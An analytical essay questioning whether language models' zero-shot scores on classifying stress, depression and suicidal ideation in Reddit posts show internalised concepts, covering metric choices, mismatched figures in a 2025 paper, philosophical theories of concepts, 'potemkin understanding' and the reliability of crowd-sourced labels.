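# Does zero-shot accuracy on stress and suicidal ideation show that a language model has internalised the concept?

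## What is the claim, and how is a zero-shot test run?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pre-training) and, after further training, follows written instructions. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to sort social media posts by whether the writer seems stressed, depressed or suicidal. Often they run a zero-shot test, in which the model gets an instruction and the post but no labelled examples. Models generally do better than chance on these tests. *Beyond Scale* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, July 2025) claims that being able to understand stress, depression or suicidal ideation zero-shot "indicates that the model has internalized relevant knowledge during pre-training", and suggests an understanding that is robust and generalises.

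The claim is that the model knows the concept, rather than getting the labels right some other way. It also concerns when the model learned the concept. How far a score supports either part depends on exactly what went into the test.

### One prompt, piece by piece

Pre-training is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. Nobody labels which writers are stressed. If the model learns anything about stress at this stage, it is because that helps it predict what people write. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with a good answer. All eight models that Jia and colleagues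 compared had also been instruction-tuned, so their scores reflect both stages.

A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled posts, even if the model's training data included thousands of them. In a few-shot test, the experimenter adds a few posts with their correct labels before the post the model has to judge.

Jia and colleagues took their experimental design from Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Mental-LLM*, including a prompt in four parts. For the stress task it might go like this:

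- **The post.** Turcan and McKeown (2019), in *Dreaddit*, print one by a high-school student who dreads school every night at bedtime and wakes with an upset stomach that lasts all day.
- **The context.** "This person wrote this paragraph on social media." The experimenter can add an instruction to read the post as a psychologist would.
- **The question.** "Is the poster stressed?"
- **The answer format.** "Respond only with 0 for no stress or 1 for stress."

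The model receives all of this as one piece of text and returns a digit, which a script compares with the dataset's label. The model gives no reasons, so a right answer gets the same score whether its grounds are good or bad.

Jia and colleagues tried three versions of the context (social media only, expert only, both) and five wordings of the question per task, and averaged the results. The wordings are not always equivalent. For suicide, Xu and colleagues asked in one version whether the poster wants to die by suicide and in another whether the poster is likely to. A person can want to die by suicide but be unlikely to do it, yet both answers are scored against the same label.

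### What the model has to detect

The stress task uses Dreaddit, a collection of Reddit posts cut into five-sentence segments. Turcan and McKeown gave their annotators a dictionary definition of stress, "mental or emotional strain or tension resulting from adverse or demanding circumstances", and explained it as being unsure that one can handle a threatening situation. However stressful the situation sounded, a segment counted as stressed only if its author was expressing stress and felt negatively about it. This second condition ruled out the pleasant nerves of a first date.

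That last condition is easy for both people and models to miss. Xu and colleagues describe a Dreaddit post whose writer calmly discusses getting nervous before job interviews. The post is labelled "not stressed", but FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all answered that the writer was stressed and cited the interviews as evidence.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. Clinicians often grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview. Its ideation levels range from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts without intent and then with some intent, to active thoughts with both intent and a plan. The scale records suicidal behaviour separately.

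None of the tests here requires a model to tell those levels apart. One dataset, SDCNL, draws on a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and another for people with depression, and labels ideation only as yes or no. For the other, CSSRS-Suicide, four psychiatrists followed the Columbia scale's guidelines to sort 500 Reddit users into five groups: supportive, indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt. The ideation group covers everything from the passive wish to the worked-out plan. Xu and colleagues also made a yes-or-no task from this dataset, "suicide risk", in which every user from "indicator" upwards counts as a yes. A model can therefore do well on suicide risk without distinguishing ideation from indicator, behavior or attempt.

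### Two ways of scoring the same answers

The two measures that matter below are macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, and both come out of a confusion matrix, a table that sets the model's answers against the labels. Here is one from Turcan and McKeown. The classifier is BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained on Dreaddit's labelled posts and then tried on the 715 segments held back for testing. (They printed the axis headings the wrong way round; the counts as arranged here reproduce their own precision and recall.)

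| | Answer: stressed | Answer: not stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Label: stressed (369) | 321 | 48 |
| Label: not stressed (346) | 106 | 240 |

Take the stressed class. Precision is the share of "stressed" answers that were right, 321 out of 427, or 0.75. Recall is the share of stressed posts that the classifier found, 321 out of 369, or 0.87. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.81$$

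The same calculation for the "not stressed" class gives 0.76. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of their recalls, 0.87 and 0.69, which is also 0.78. This agreement is expected when a dataset is split almost evenly, but it weakens when a classifier heavily favours one answer.

The extreme case, which Turcan and McKeown used as their baseline, is a program that answers "stressed" every time without reading anything. Its precision is 0.516, the share of stressed posts, and its recall is perfect, so its F1 on the stressed class is 0.68. Its F1 on the other class is zero, which makes its macro-F1 about 0.34. Its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.50.

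So a program that cannot tell the classes apart can score 0.68, 0.50 or 0.34, depending on the metric. A model with a macro-F1 of 0.64 on this dataset is far better than that program, but a reader who compares 0.64 with 0.68 would conclude the opposite. Papers in this area often write just "F1", and the reader has to work out which kind.

### From ChatGPT to small models

Lamichhane (2023), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT for NLP-based Mental Health Applications*, ran an early version of the test on ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5. Lamichhane prompted the model once per post, with a one-sentence question about which class the post belonged to and an instruction to reply with only the class name. The F1 scores were 0.73 for stress, 0.86 for depression and 0.37 for the five suicidality groups. A baseline that always gave the most common class scored 0.35, 0.60 and 0.19.

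Lamichhane specifies an F1 weighted by class size for the five-group task but doesn't say which kind of F1 was used for the other two. The depression baseline suggests it was weighted there too. With 1,293 depressed posts and 548 others, always answering "depressed" would score 0.83 on the depressed class, 0.41 on macro-F1 and 0.58 on weighted F1, and only the last is near the reported 0.60. ChatGPT's 0.86 on depression is therefore probably a weighted figure, raised slightly by the larger class, but balanced accuracy on the same task was 0.85, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of average. On the suicidality task, ChatGPT put most users under ideation. Lamichhane concludes only that the model can infer a user's mental state "to an extent".

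Xu and colleagues tested this systematically in a paper first posted in 2023 and published in March 2024. They used six models (Alpaca, Alpaca-LoRA, FLAN-T5, LLaMA2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and defined six tasks on four Reddit datasets. They tried zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and finally instruction tuning on the mental health data. They called the zero-shot results "promising yet limited". GPT-4's balanced accuracy on stress was 0.70 with the plainest prompt and 0.725 with the best one. Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), improved from 0.59 to 0.82 after they tuned it on the training portions of all six tasks.

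Some models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. On the SDCNL suicide task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 with no context, worse than a coin flip, and 0.63 when told that the text came from social media and that it should answer as a psychologist. GPT-4's score barely changed. Xu and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 already held similar information "in its knowledge space", a tentative form of the inference that Jia and colleagues later made outright.

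Jia and colleagues kept the six tasks and the four datasets and asked whether models small enough to run on a phone could do as well. They tested five: Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. For comparison they listed three larger ones, Alpaca-7B, FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. These are their zero-shot results in macro-F1, with Gemma-2B, the weakest small model on every task, and Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest:

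| Task | Gemma-2B | Phi-3.5-mini | Mean, five small | Mean, three larger | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (Dreaddit) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Depression (DepSeverity) | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Suicidal ideation (SDCNL) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Suicide risk (CSSRS-Suicide) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Depression, four levels | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
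| Suicide risk, five levels | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The paper's headline result is that small models score within two points of large ones on the yes-or-no tasks, 0.64 against 0.66. Those two numbers are the means for stress alone. The means across all four yes-or-no tasks in the table are 0.63 and 0.65, so the gap is still two points.

These figures don't support the paper's subtitle, which describes small models as "comparable to GPT-4". GPT-4 averages about 0.76 on the yes-or-no tasks, Phi-3.5-mini 0.69 and Gemma-2B 0.60. The small and larger models have similar group averages because Alpaca and FLAN-T5, at 0.58 and 0.60, lower the larger models' mean. Differences of a point or two would be hard to interpret anyway, because the CSSRS-Suicide test set has 100 users, and at that size chance alone can easily shift a score near 0.6 by five points.

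Every model does much worse on the severity tasks. Jia and colleagues give the drop as over 30% in one place, measured in percentage points, and about 50% in another, measured relative to the starting score. They attribute it to the difficulty of the task, which they say larger models do not overcome. The drop is partly due to the greater number of categories, which leaves more ways to be wrong, but GPT-4's score of 0.47 on four levels of depression is still low.

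The few-shot results are somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim about pre-training. With one to four examples per label in the prompt, Phi-3-mini rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on stress, above GPT-4. Jia and colleagues present this as a sign that small models adapt quickly, but fifteen points is a lot to gain from a few examples of a concept the model had already internalised. The scores fit two explanations. The examples may mainly show the model where Dreaddit's annotators set the threshold for stress, in which case the zero-shot score understates how well the model had internalised the concept. Or the model may have internalised the concept only loosely before it was given the examples.

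### Figures that do not match their source

Jia and colleagues ran the small models themselves and say they took baseline results for the larger ones from Xu and colleagues, but the numbers don't match. On the SDCNL suicide task, Jia and colleagues give GPT-4 a macro-F1 of 0.80 and Alpaca 0.64, while Xu and colleagues give them 0.644 and 0.493 with the basic prompt.

The obvious explanation is the change of measure, because Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy. It cannot be right for this task. Suppose that the two classes are equally large, write $A$ for balanced accuracy and $d$ for the difference between the two recalls. Then

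$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{4A - d^2}{4 - d^2}$$

and since $A$ is at most 1, this is never larger than $A$. Leaning towards one answer only lowers it. The SDCNL test set splits 49.1% to 50.9%, close enough to equal that the correction does not show in two decimals. A balanced accuracy of 0.644 therefore means a macro-F1 of 0.64 or less, and no conversion turns it into 0.80.

Picking the best prompt doesn't help either, since GPT-4's best score on SDCNL was 0.647. None of Xu and colleagues' results for that task reaches 0.80, and the best model they trained on it got 0.73. Jia and colleagues could not have copied F1 scores by mistake, because the results tables, including those in the appendix, report balanced accuracy and no F1 scores. The abstract of the published version also gives the gains in balanced accuracy.

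Not all the discrepancies favour the larger models. On suicide risk, Jia and colleagues report 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.56 for FLAN-T5, while Xu and colleagues report 0.760 and 0.667. The suicide-risk classes are uneven, so a change of measure could explain some of the difference.

Other entries suggest that macro-F1 and balanced accuracy were mixed up. Jia and colleagues list a "naive baseline" under macro-F1 of 0.50 on the yes-or-no tasks, 0.25 on four levels and 0.20 on five. A constant answer gets these scores on balanced accuracy, and they exactly match Xu and colleagues' majority baseline. On macro-F1, always answering "stressed" scores 0.34, as shown above.

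The few-shot table lists each larger model's score and its change from zero-shot. Alpaca, for example, gains 3.9 points on stress and 19.7 on depression severity. All nine changes match the changes in balanced accuracy calculated from Xu and colleagues' tables. Adding them to Jia and colleagues' zero-shot F1 scores gives, after rounding, the few-shot F1 scores that Jia and colleagues report. If the figures were produced this way, the few-shot comparison between small and larger models uses scores that add changes in balanced accuracy to F1.

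Jia and colleagues do not mention any conversion or any rerun of the larger models, so the source of the 0.80 remains unexplained. This mismatch mostly weakens the comparison by size. It does not affect the small models' own zero-shot scores, which are the basis for the inference about internalised knowledge. Their macro-F1 of 0.61 to 0.70 on stress is well above the 0.34 for a constant answer.

### The inference since then

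Several of the same researchers later built a small model for the purpose. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) reused the four-part prompt for their zero-shot comparisons, then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks at once. Part of its training objective approximates balanced accuracy, to stop the model from favouring the most common label. They report an average improvement of 15.2% over the best small model without such training. Their review of earlier work credits Lamichhane with showing what language models can do with "no prior knowledge" of mental health prediction. This presumably means no training on the task, but the phrase is strange given that the July paper treated success on the same kind of test as evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

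Researchers still draw this inference. In November 2026, Belay, Ameer and colleagues wrote in *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* that zero-shot and few-shot results suggest that models "internalize rich and affective knowledge during pretraining". Their experiments compared prompts. One asked the model to reason step by step in the usual way. Another used a psychological theory that an emotion is bodily arousal plus the label a person puts on it, and asked the model to look for both. On stress, Gemma-3-27B, a newer and larger relative of Gemma-2B, scored an F1 of 63.1% with the ordinary prompt and 76.5% with the theory-based one. Its pre-training was the same both times, so a single zero-shot score cannot directly measure what the model learned in pre-training.

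## What would it mean for a model to have internalised a concept?

Jia and colleagues start from "the ability to understand" a concept zero-shot and conclude that the model picked up the knowledge in pre-training. What they measured was a score. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The model scores above chance.
2. The labels track the concept, so that the posts labelled "stressed" really are the ones whose writers express stress.
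3. Only a grasp of the concept explains the score.
4. The model got that grasp from pre-training.

The small models satisfy premise 1 on stress. Doubts about what the labels measure (their construct validity) count against premise 2. If a label mostly records which forum a post came from, a high score shows that the model can tell forums apart.

Premise 3 faces the most objections. Single words may predict the label (lexical cues), the input may reveal the label (label leakage), or the test posts may have been in the model's training data (contamination). Each would produce the score even if the model had not internalised the concept. An objection to premise 4 is that all these models were instruction-tuned, possibly on examples of the same task.

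A successful objection leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. The word "only" makes premise 3 stronger than Jia and colleagues need. It would be enough for grasp of the concept to be the best explanation. But they would then have to compare it with the other explanations, and their only reference point besides other models is a naive baseline. Premises 3 and 4 also depend on what counts as grasping the concept.

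### Four things "internalised" can mean

Take an invented post:

> I have two exams tomorrow, rent is due Friday, and my manager has moved my shift again. Last year I wouldn't have coped. Tonight I made soup and read my notes once, and now I'm going to bed.

By the rule that Dreaddit's annotators followed, the right answer is "not stressed". The writer's circumstances are demanding, but the writer expresses no strain.

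In the weakest sense of "internalised", the model associates certain words with the label. "Exams", "rent due" and "flattened" probably appear more often in stressed people's posts than in other people's. A model with only these associations would wrongly answer "stressed" here, but it might well be right on most posts, because people with exams and rent due often are stressed.

Internalising a concept can also mean that the model sorts posts reliably, including awkward ones like the soup post. A yes-or-no test measures sorting, but one right answer is weak evidence because a guess would be right half the time. Several hundred posts give much better evidence, but only about posts like those in the dataset. Suppose that the wording matches the writer's state in 90 posts out of 100, and the other ten are like the soup post. A program that uses wording alone can score 90%. A model that scores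 70% could be judging imperfectly by either wording or stress.

A more demanding meaning is that the model can apply a definition to a new case and draw the right inferences. Given that stress involves doubting whether one can handle a threatening situation, the model would infer that this writer faces a threat but doesn't doubt being able to handle it. It would also infer that the writer probably was stressed in weeks like this last year. It would change its answer if the last sentence became "I've read the same page nine times and none of it goes in", but not if the soup became toast. An experimenter can test those edits by asking a yes-or-no question about both versions, but the inference about last year needs a separate question.

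In the strongest sense, a model has internalised the concept if some pattern of activity inside the network represents that the writer is stressed. The pattern must appear for "I can't cope" and for a stomach ache every school night, but not for the soup post. It must also cause the answer, so that suppressing it would change the model's output. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot establish this; it requires examining the network's internal activity.

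The ordering is slightly too simple, because a model could have an internal representation of stress that drives its answers and still apply it badly.

### What philosophers require of a concept

Philosophers disagree about which of these amounts to having a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main views of what concepts are. The first is that they are abilities. Someone might have the concept CAT, for example, by being able to tell cats from other animals and to work out some of what follows from something's being a cat. The second, the default in cognitive science, is that they are mental representations from which a mind builds its thoughts. The third is that they are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which a thinker "grasps". A thorough enough test of sorting and inference would settle whether a model has a concept if concepts are abilities,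 but if they are representations, the test would only be evidence that the model has one inside it.

Related theories identify a concept by its inferential role, meaning its connections with other concepts. PhilPapers' *Inferential theories of concepts*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, gives the example of PLUS, the concept that plays the right part in inferences about addition. Some of these theories require only a few inferences, and a model could plausibly make a few about stress. Others require most or all of them. The usual objection to these stricter theories is that no two people share all their beliefs, so two psychiatrists would hardly share a concept of stress.

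Prototype theory is more favourable to word matching. It holds that something falls under a concept if it has enough of the typical features, so judging by resemblance is part of how people use concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory works best for quick judgements. But even children say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. The soup post is a similar case for stress, because it looks like a stressed post but the right answer depends on more than that resemblance.

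In *Having Concepts*, Fodor proposed that having the concept C is being able to think about Cs "as such", and rejected the idea that it is a matter of sorting cases or recognising inferences. This is a higher standard, but it is hard to test. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) adds the requirement that a thinker know what the sorting is for. A player has the concept of a winning position because they know that the aim of the game is to reach one. The equivalent for suicidal ideation might be knowing that the classification guides what a clinician asks next and how quickly someone acts. A model could return the right digit every time without knowing any of that.

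Concepts must also recombine. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes them as "recombinable elements" of thought. The thought that birds fly, for example, uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, each available for other thoughts. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition in 1982, now known as the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any *b* they can think about. A model that met this condition for stress could handle "I'm stressed" and also "my sister is stressed and I'm not", "I was stressed last year" and "I'm afraid the new job will stress me". All four contain "stress" or "stressed", but only the first plainly describes a writer who is stressed now.

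Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar argument against neural networks. A mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they argued that nothing in a network's architecture guarantees this. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that the rival theory, on which thought has a sentence-like structure, doesn't guarantee it either. If neither architecture guarantees the ability, we have to test each system for it. Language models have sometimes failed such tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A", so they can name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent.

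### Whether text alone can teach meaning

One well-known argument would defeat the claim about pre-training whatever the score. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where each pair $(e, i)$ joins an expression $e$ to a communicative intent $i$. To understand is to recover $i$ from $e$. Pre-training supplies expressions and never the intents, so, they argue, a model trained on text alone has no way to learn the relation.

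Their illustration is a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to two English speakers. It learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that speaker's place. It handles small talk, and when the other speaker describes a home-made coconut catapult, its reply of "Cool idea, great job!" is convincing enough. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help her, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

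Giving a yes-or-no label for stress is closer to the small talk than to answering the bear message. Dreaddit's annotators also had only text in front of them, but they could draw on a lifetime of being stressed and knowing stressed people, whereas a model can draw only on other text. A test with a one-digit answer may never expose that difference. Bender and Koller expected that a sensitive enough test would. When they gave GPT-2 the bear message, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, so that prediction has held up poorly, but their training also goes beyond plain text prediction, which puts them outside the argument as stated.

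The theoretical reply, made by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill in 2022, is that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, and text is full of such relations. There is some evidence for this. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2021 finding that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a geometry that aligns with human colour perception. The reply looks at least as plausible for stress, which people learn about largely by talking to each other. If it is right, pre-training could teach a model the concept, but that doesn't show that a given model has learned it.

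### Whether behaviour can settle it

Even perfect answers might not show that a model has internalised a concept. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold any hour-long typed conversation as well as a person. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one side replies sensibly, which is a finite but enormous number. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

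Two of Block's other examples are closer to a test on Reddit posts. One is a program from the 1960s that posed as a psychiatrist. It looked for ranked keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" drew a stock reply about fathers, yet its creator's secretary asked to be alone with it. The other is Jones, who does brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A model that relies on lexical cues resembles the psychiatrist program, and one that has memorised the test labels resembles Jones.

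The natural reply is that people also infer one another's understanding from behaviour. Supervisors trust a trainee psychiatrist's judgement without examining the trainee's brain. Block quotes Michael Dummett's argument that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, one could ascribe knowledge of the language to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different its internal workings. Block agrees that Martians who talked and traded with humans as equals would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently, but he denies that every way of producing such behaviour counts as intelligent.

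Behaviour is evidence, as the reply says, but it is good evidence about a trainee because people already know roughly how trainees arrive at their answers. A model may have memorised the labels of several hundred Reddit posts, which no trainee has done. The same score therefore supports a weaker conclusion about the model until someone rules out shortcuts like this one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that the philosopher O'Connor goes further, concluding that behavioural evidence alone cannot settle whether language models take part in language as people do.

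Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think the question of whether models understand is too coarse. Research on models' internals has found memorised passages and shallow word statistics, but also more sophisticated mechanisms, sometimes in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz sort understanding into three tiers. In the soup example, conceptual understanding would link the many ways a person can show stress. State-of-the-world understanding would register that this writer is calm tonight. Principled understanding would capture the rule that connects demands, doubt and strain.

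An internal feature that resembles a concept should respond to many descriptions of the same thing, respond at full strength only to that thing, and influence what the model does. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that met all three criteria; when they turned it up far enough, the model described itself as the bridge. Shallow mechanisms persist alongside such features, so finding a feature for stress would not show that it produced a particular score. Beckmann and Queloz would ask which mechanism the model used on that task.

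### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported, but still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Poor performance can also reflect a real lack of competence. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lacked the vocal tract for speech taught one sign language, but it never learned the grammar. Firestone recommends making comparisons "species-fair" by removing obstacles unrelated to the knowledge being tested.

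Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that people apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. People readily say that a model can succeed without competence, as a cheating student does, but forget that a competent model can fail, as a nervous student does. In one case they discuss, humans had done better than models on complicated nested sentences, but the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

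Mental health tests have the same mismatch. Dreaddit's annotators worked from a definition, but Jia and colleagues' sample prompt gives the model none. It also allows only a digit in reply, so the model cannot write out its reasoning, which often improves answers. Their zero-shot scores may therefore understate what the models know, which would fit Phi-3-mini's large gain from a few examples. The distinction makes both high and low scores weaker evidence of whether a model has internalised a concept.

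Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method because it isn't human. A network that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, while a lookup table of memorised sums is not. On this view, a model may recognise stress by a method very unlike ours, provided the method still works on new and difficult posts.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few dozen exam questions can tell a teacher a lot about a student because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will catch the error.

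They put this formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each text as valid or not, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the interpretations that people might actually have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of items for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

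Any person who gets the keystone items right has understood the concept. The guarantee depends on $f \in \mathcal{F}_h$. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it can get every item in $S$ right and still have the wrong $f$. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

The soup post shows how that could happen. A person who misunderstands stress will probably count any hard situation as stress, and so get the post wrong. A model that answered "not stressed" whenever a post mentioned food would pass, and nobody writing a test for people would think to check for that.

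Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing how well models define a concept with how well they use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples as true instances of the concept or not, write an instance that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an instance. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

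The "potemkin rate" is how often a model answers questions wrongly about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers doubled this rate so that a value of 1 corresponds to chance.

| Task | Reported rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

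They also checked whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether its own output was an instance. The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is also doubled, so the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. The rate ranged from under 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, to about 32% for GPT-4o.

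The last procedure was automated. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. The rate was 0.62, or 31% after halving. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound, since a model may also accept its own wrong answers. But some of the disagreements may be calculation errors rather than failures to understand the concept.

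*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. It also objects that the study has no human baseline and that its examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which the post's author finds an odd source. The post criticises the doubling for making the numbers look worse, but overcorrects by halving all three rates in the table when only the classification rate needed it.

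The missing baseline seems the most serious of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues answer it only with examples of failures that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. The odd source makes the study more relevant here, because judging Reddit posts for a psychological category is nearly the same task as in the mental health tests. Some of the other tasks also require unrelated skills, such as counting syllables for a haiku, and failing at those may be weak evidence about whether a model understands the concept.

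The study also works in the opposite direction from Jia and colleagues, who infer an understanding of stress from fairly good classification. It starts from good definitions and finds poor use. In a supplementary analysis closer to the inference about stress, Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as the definition, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about the concept. Requiring the classifications helped only modestly. But if the criterion was ten right out of ten, it was strict. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it in only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of cases.

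Newer models still show some of these gaps. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified definitions and asked models to judge them. No model caught the flaw in 69 of the definitions, often because the missing element was easy to fill in. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in a missing element in its reasoning and then approved the definition that lacked it. A hurried human reader might do the same. Here too, the mistake suggests that the model knew the term but failed to check the text.

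In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and then repair the definitions, over thousands of rounds. The definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate. A model acting as judge agreed moderately well with human experts about which counterexamples were valid, but it accepted roughly twice as many as the experts did.

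## What do the labels in these tests measure?

A zero-shot score is evidence about stress or suicidal ideation only if the labels track them, as the second premise of the inference requires.

Psychologists call this requirement construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955 for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. A questionnaire about anxiety has construct validity to the degree that it measures anxiety and not, for example, a readiness to complain. Nobody can compare the score with the anxiety itself, so the evidence has to be indirect. Tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should give different results (discriminant validity).

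AI researchers have started to borrow the idea of construct validity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability the benchmark is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues also advise anyone who reuses a dataset to check for and report its weaknesses. Jia and colleagues took all four of their datasets, labels included, from Xu and colleagues, who had taken them from the four teams that made them.

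### A vote on five sentences

Turcan and McKeown paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to label 4,000 Dreaddit segments. At least five workers judged each segment as "Stress", "Not Stress" or "Can't Tell", and the majority vote became the label. Turcan and McKeown discarded judgements from workers who failed check questions, then removed every segment on which at least half the workers had chosen "Can't Tell", which left 3,553 segments. The test therefore lacks some of the hardest segments, which probably makes it easier than judging stress in unfiltered Reddit posts.

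The label records what most of the workers inferred from five sentences, so a stressed person who wrote calmly counts as "not stressed".

They also disagreed a good deal. Turcan and McKeown report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, and $P_e$ is the share who would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall frequencies. Dreaddit's labels split almost evenly, so $P_e$ is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.47 means two annotators agree about 74% of the time. All the annotators agreed on 39% of segments. On another 32%, the majority was three out of five or less. One of these was a post about a dog with diabetes, a large vet's bill and an approaching eviction. Three of five workers chose "stress", although their instructions were to judge what the author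 expressed rather than how stressful the situation sounded.

Disagreement puts a ceiling on the score, because a judge who is always right still loses a point wherever the label is wrong. How low the ceiling is depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose first that every segment has a true answer and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Agreement of 74% between pairs then implies that $p$ is about 0.84, and a majority of five is right with probability

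$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k} \approx 0.97$$

So a perfect judge would score about 0.97. But random slips of this kind would produce three-to-two splits on only about 18% of segments, and the actual figure is about 32%. The disagreement must therefore be concentrated on segments that are hard to label. If the labels on those segments are no better than chance and all the other labels are right, a perfect judge would score about 0.84.

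The lower figure looks more realistic. The best model in Xu and colleagues' comparison, which was trained on Dreaddit's labels, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83. The annotators matched the final label about 81% of the time on average, even though their own votes helped decide it. GPT-4's best zero-shot score was 0.725, so noisy labels account for some of its errors but probably not all of them.

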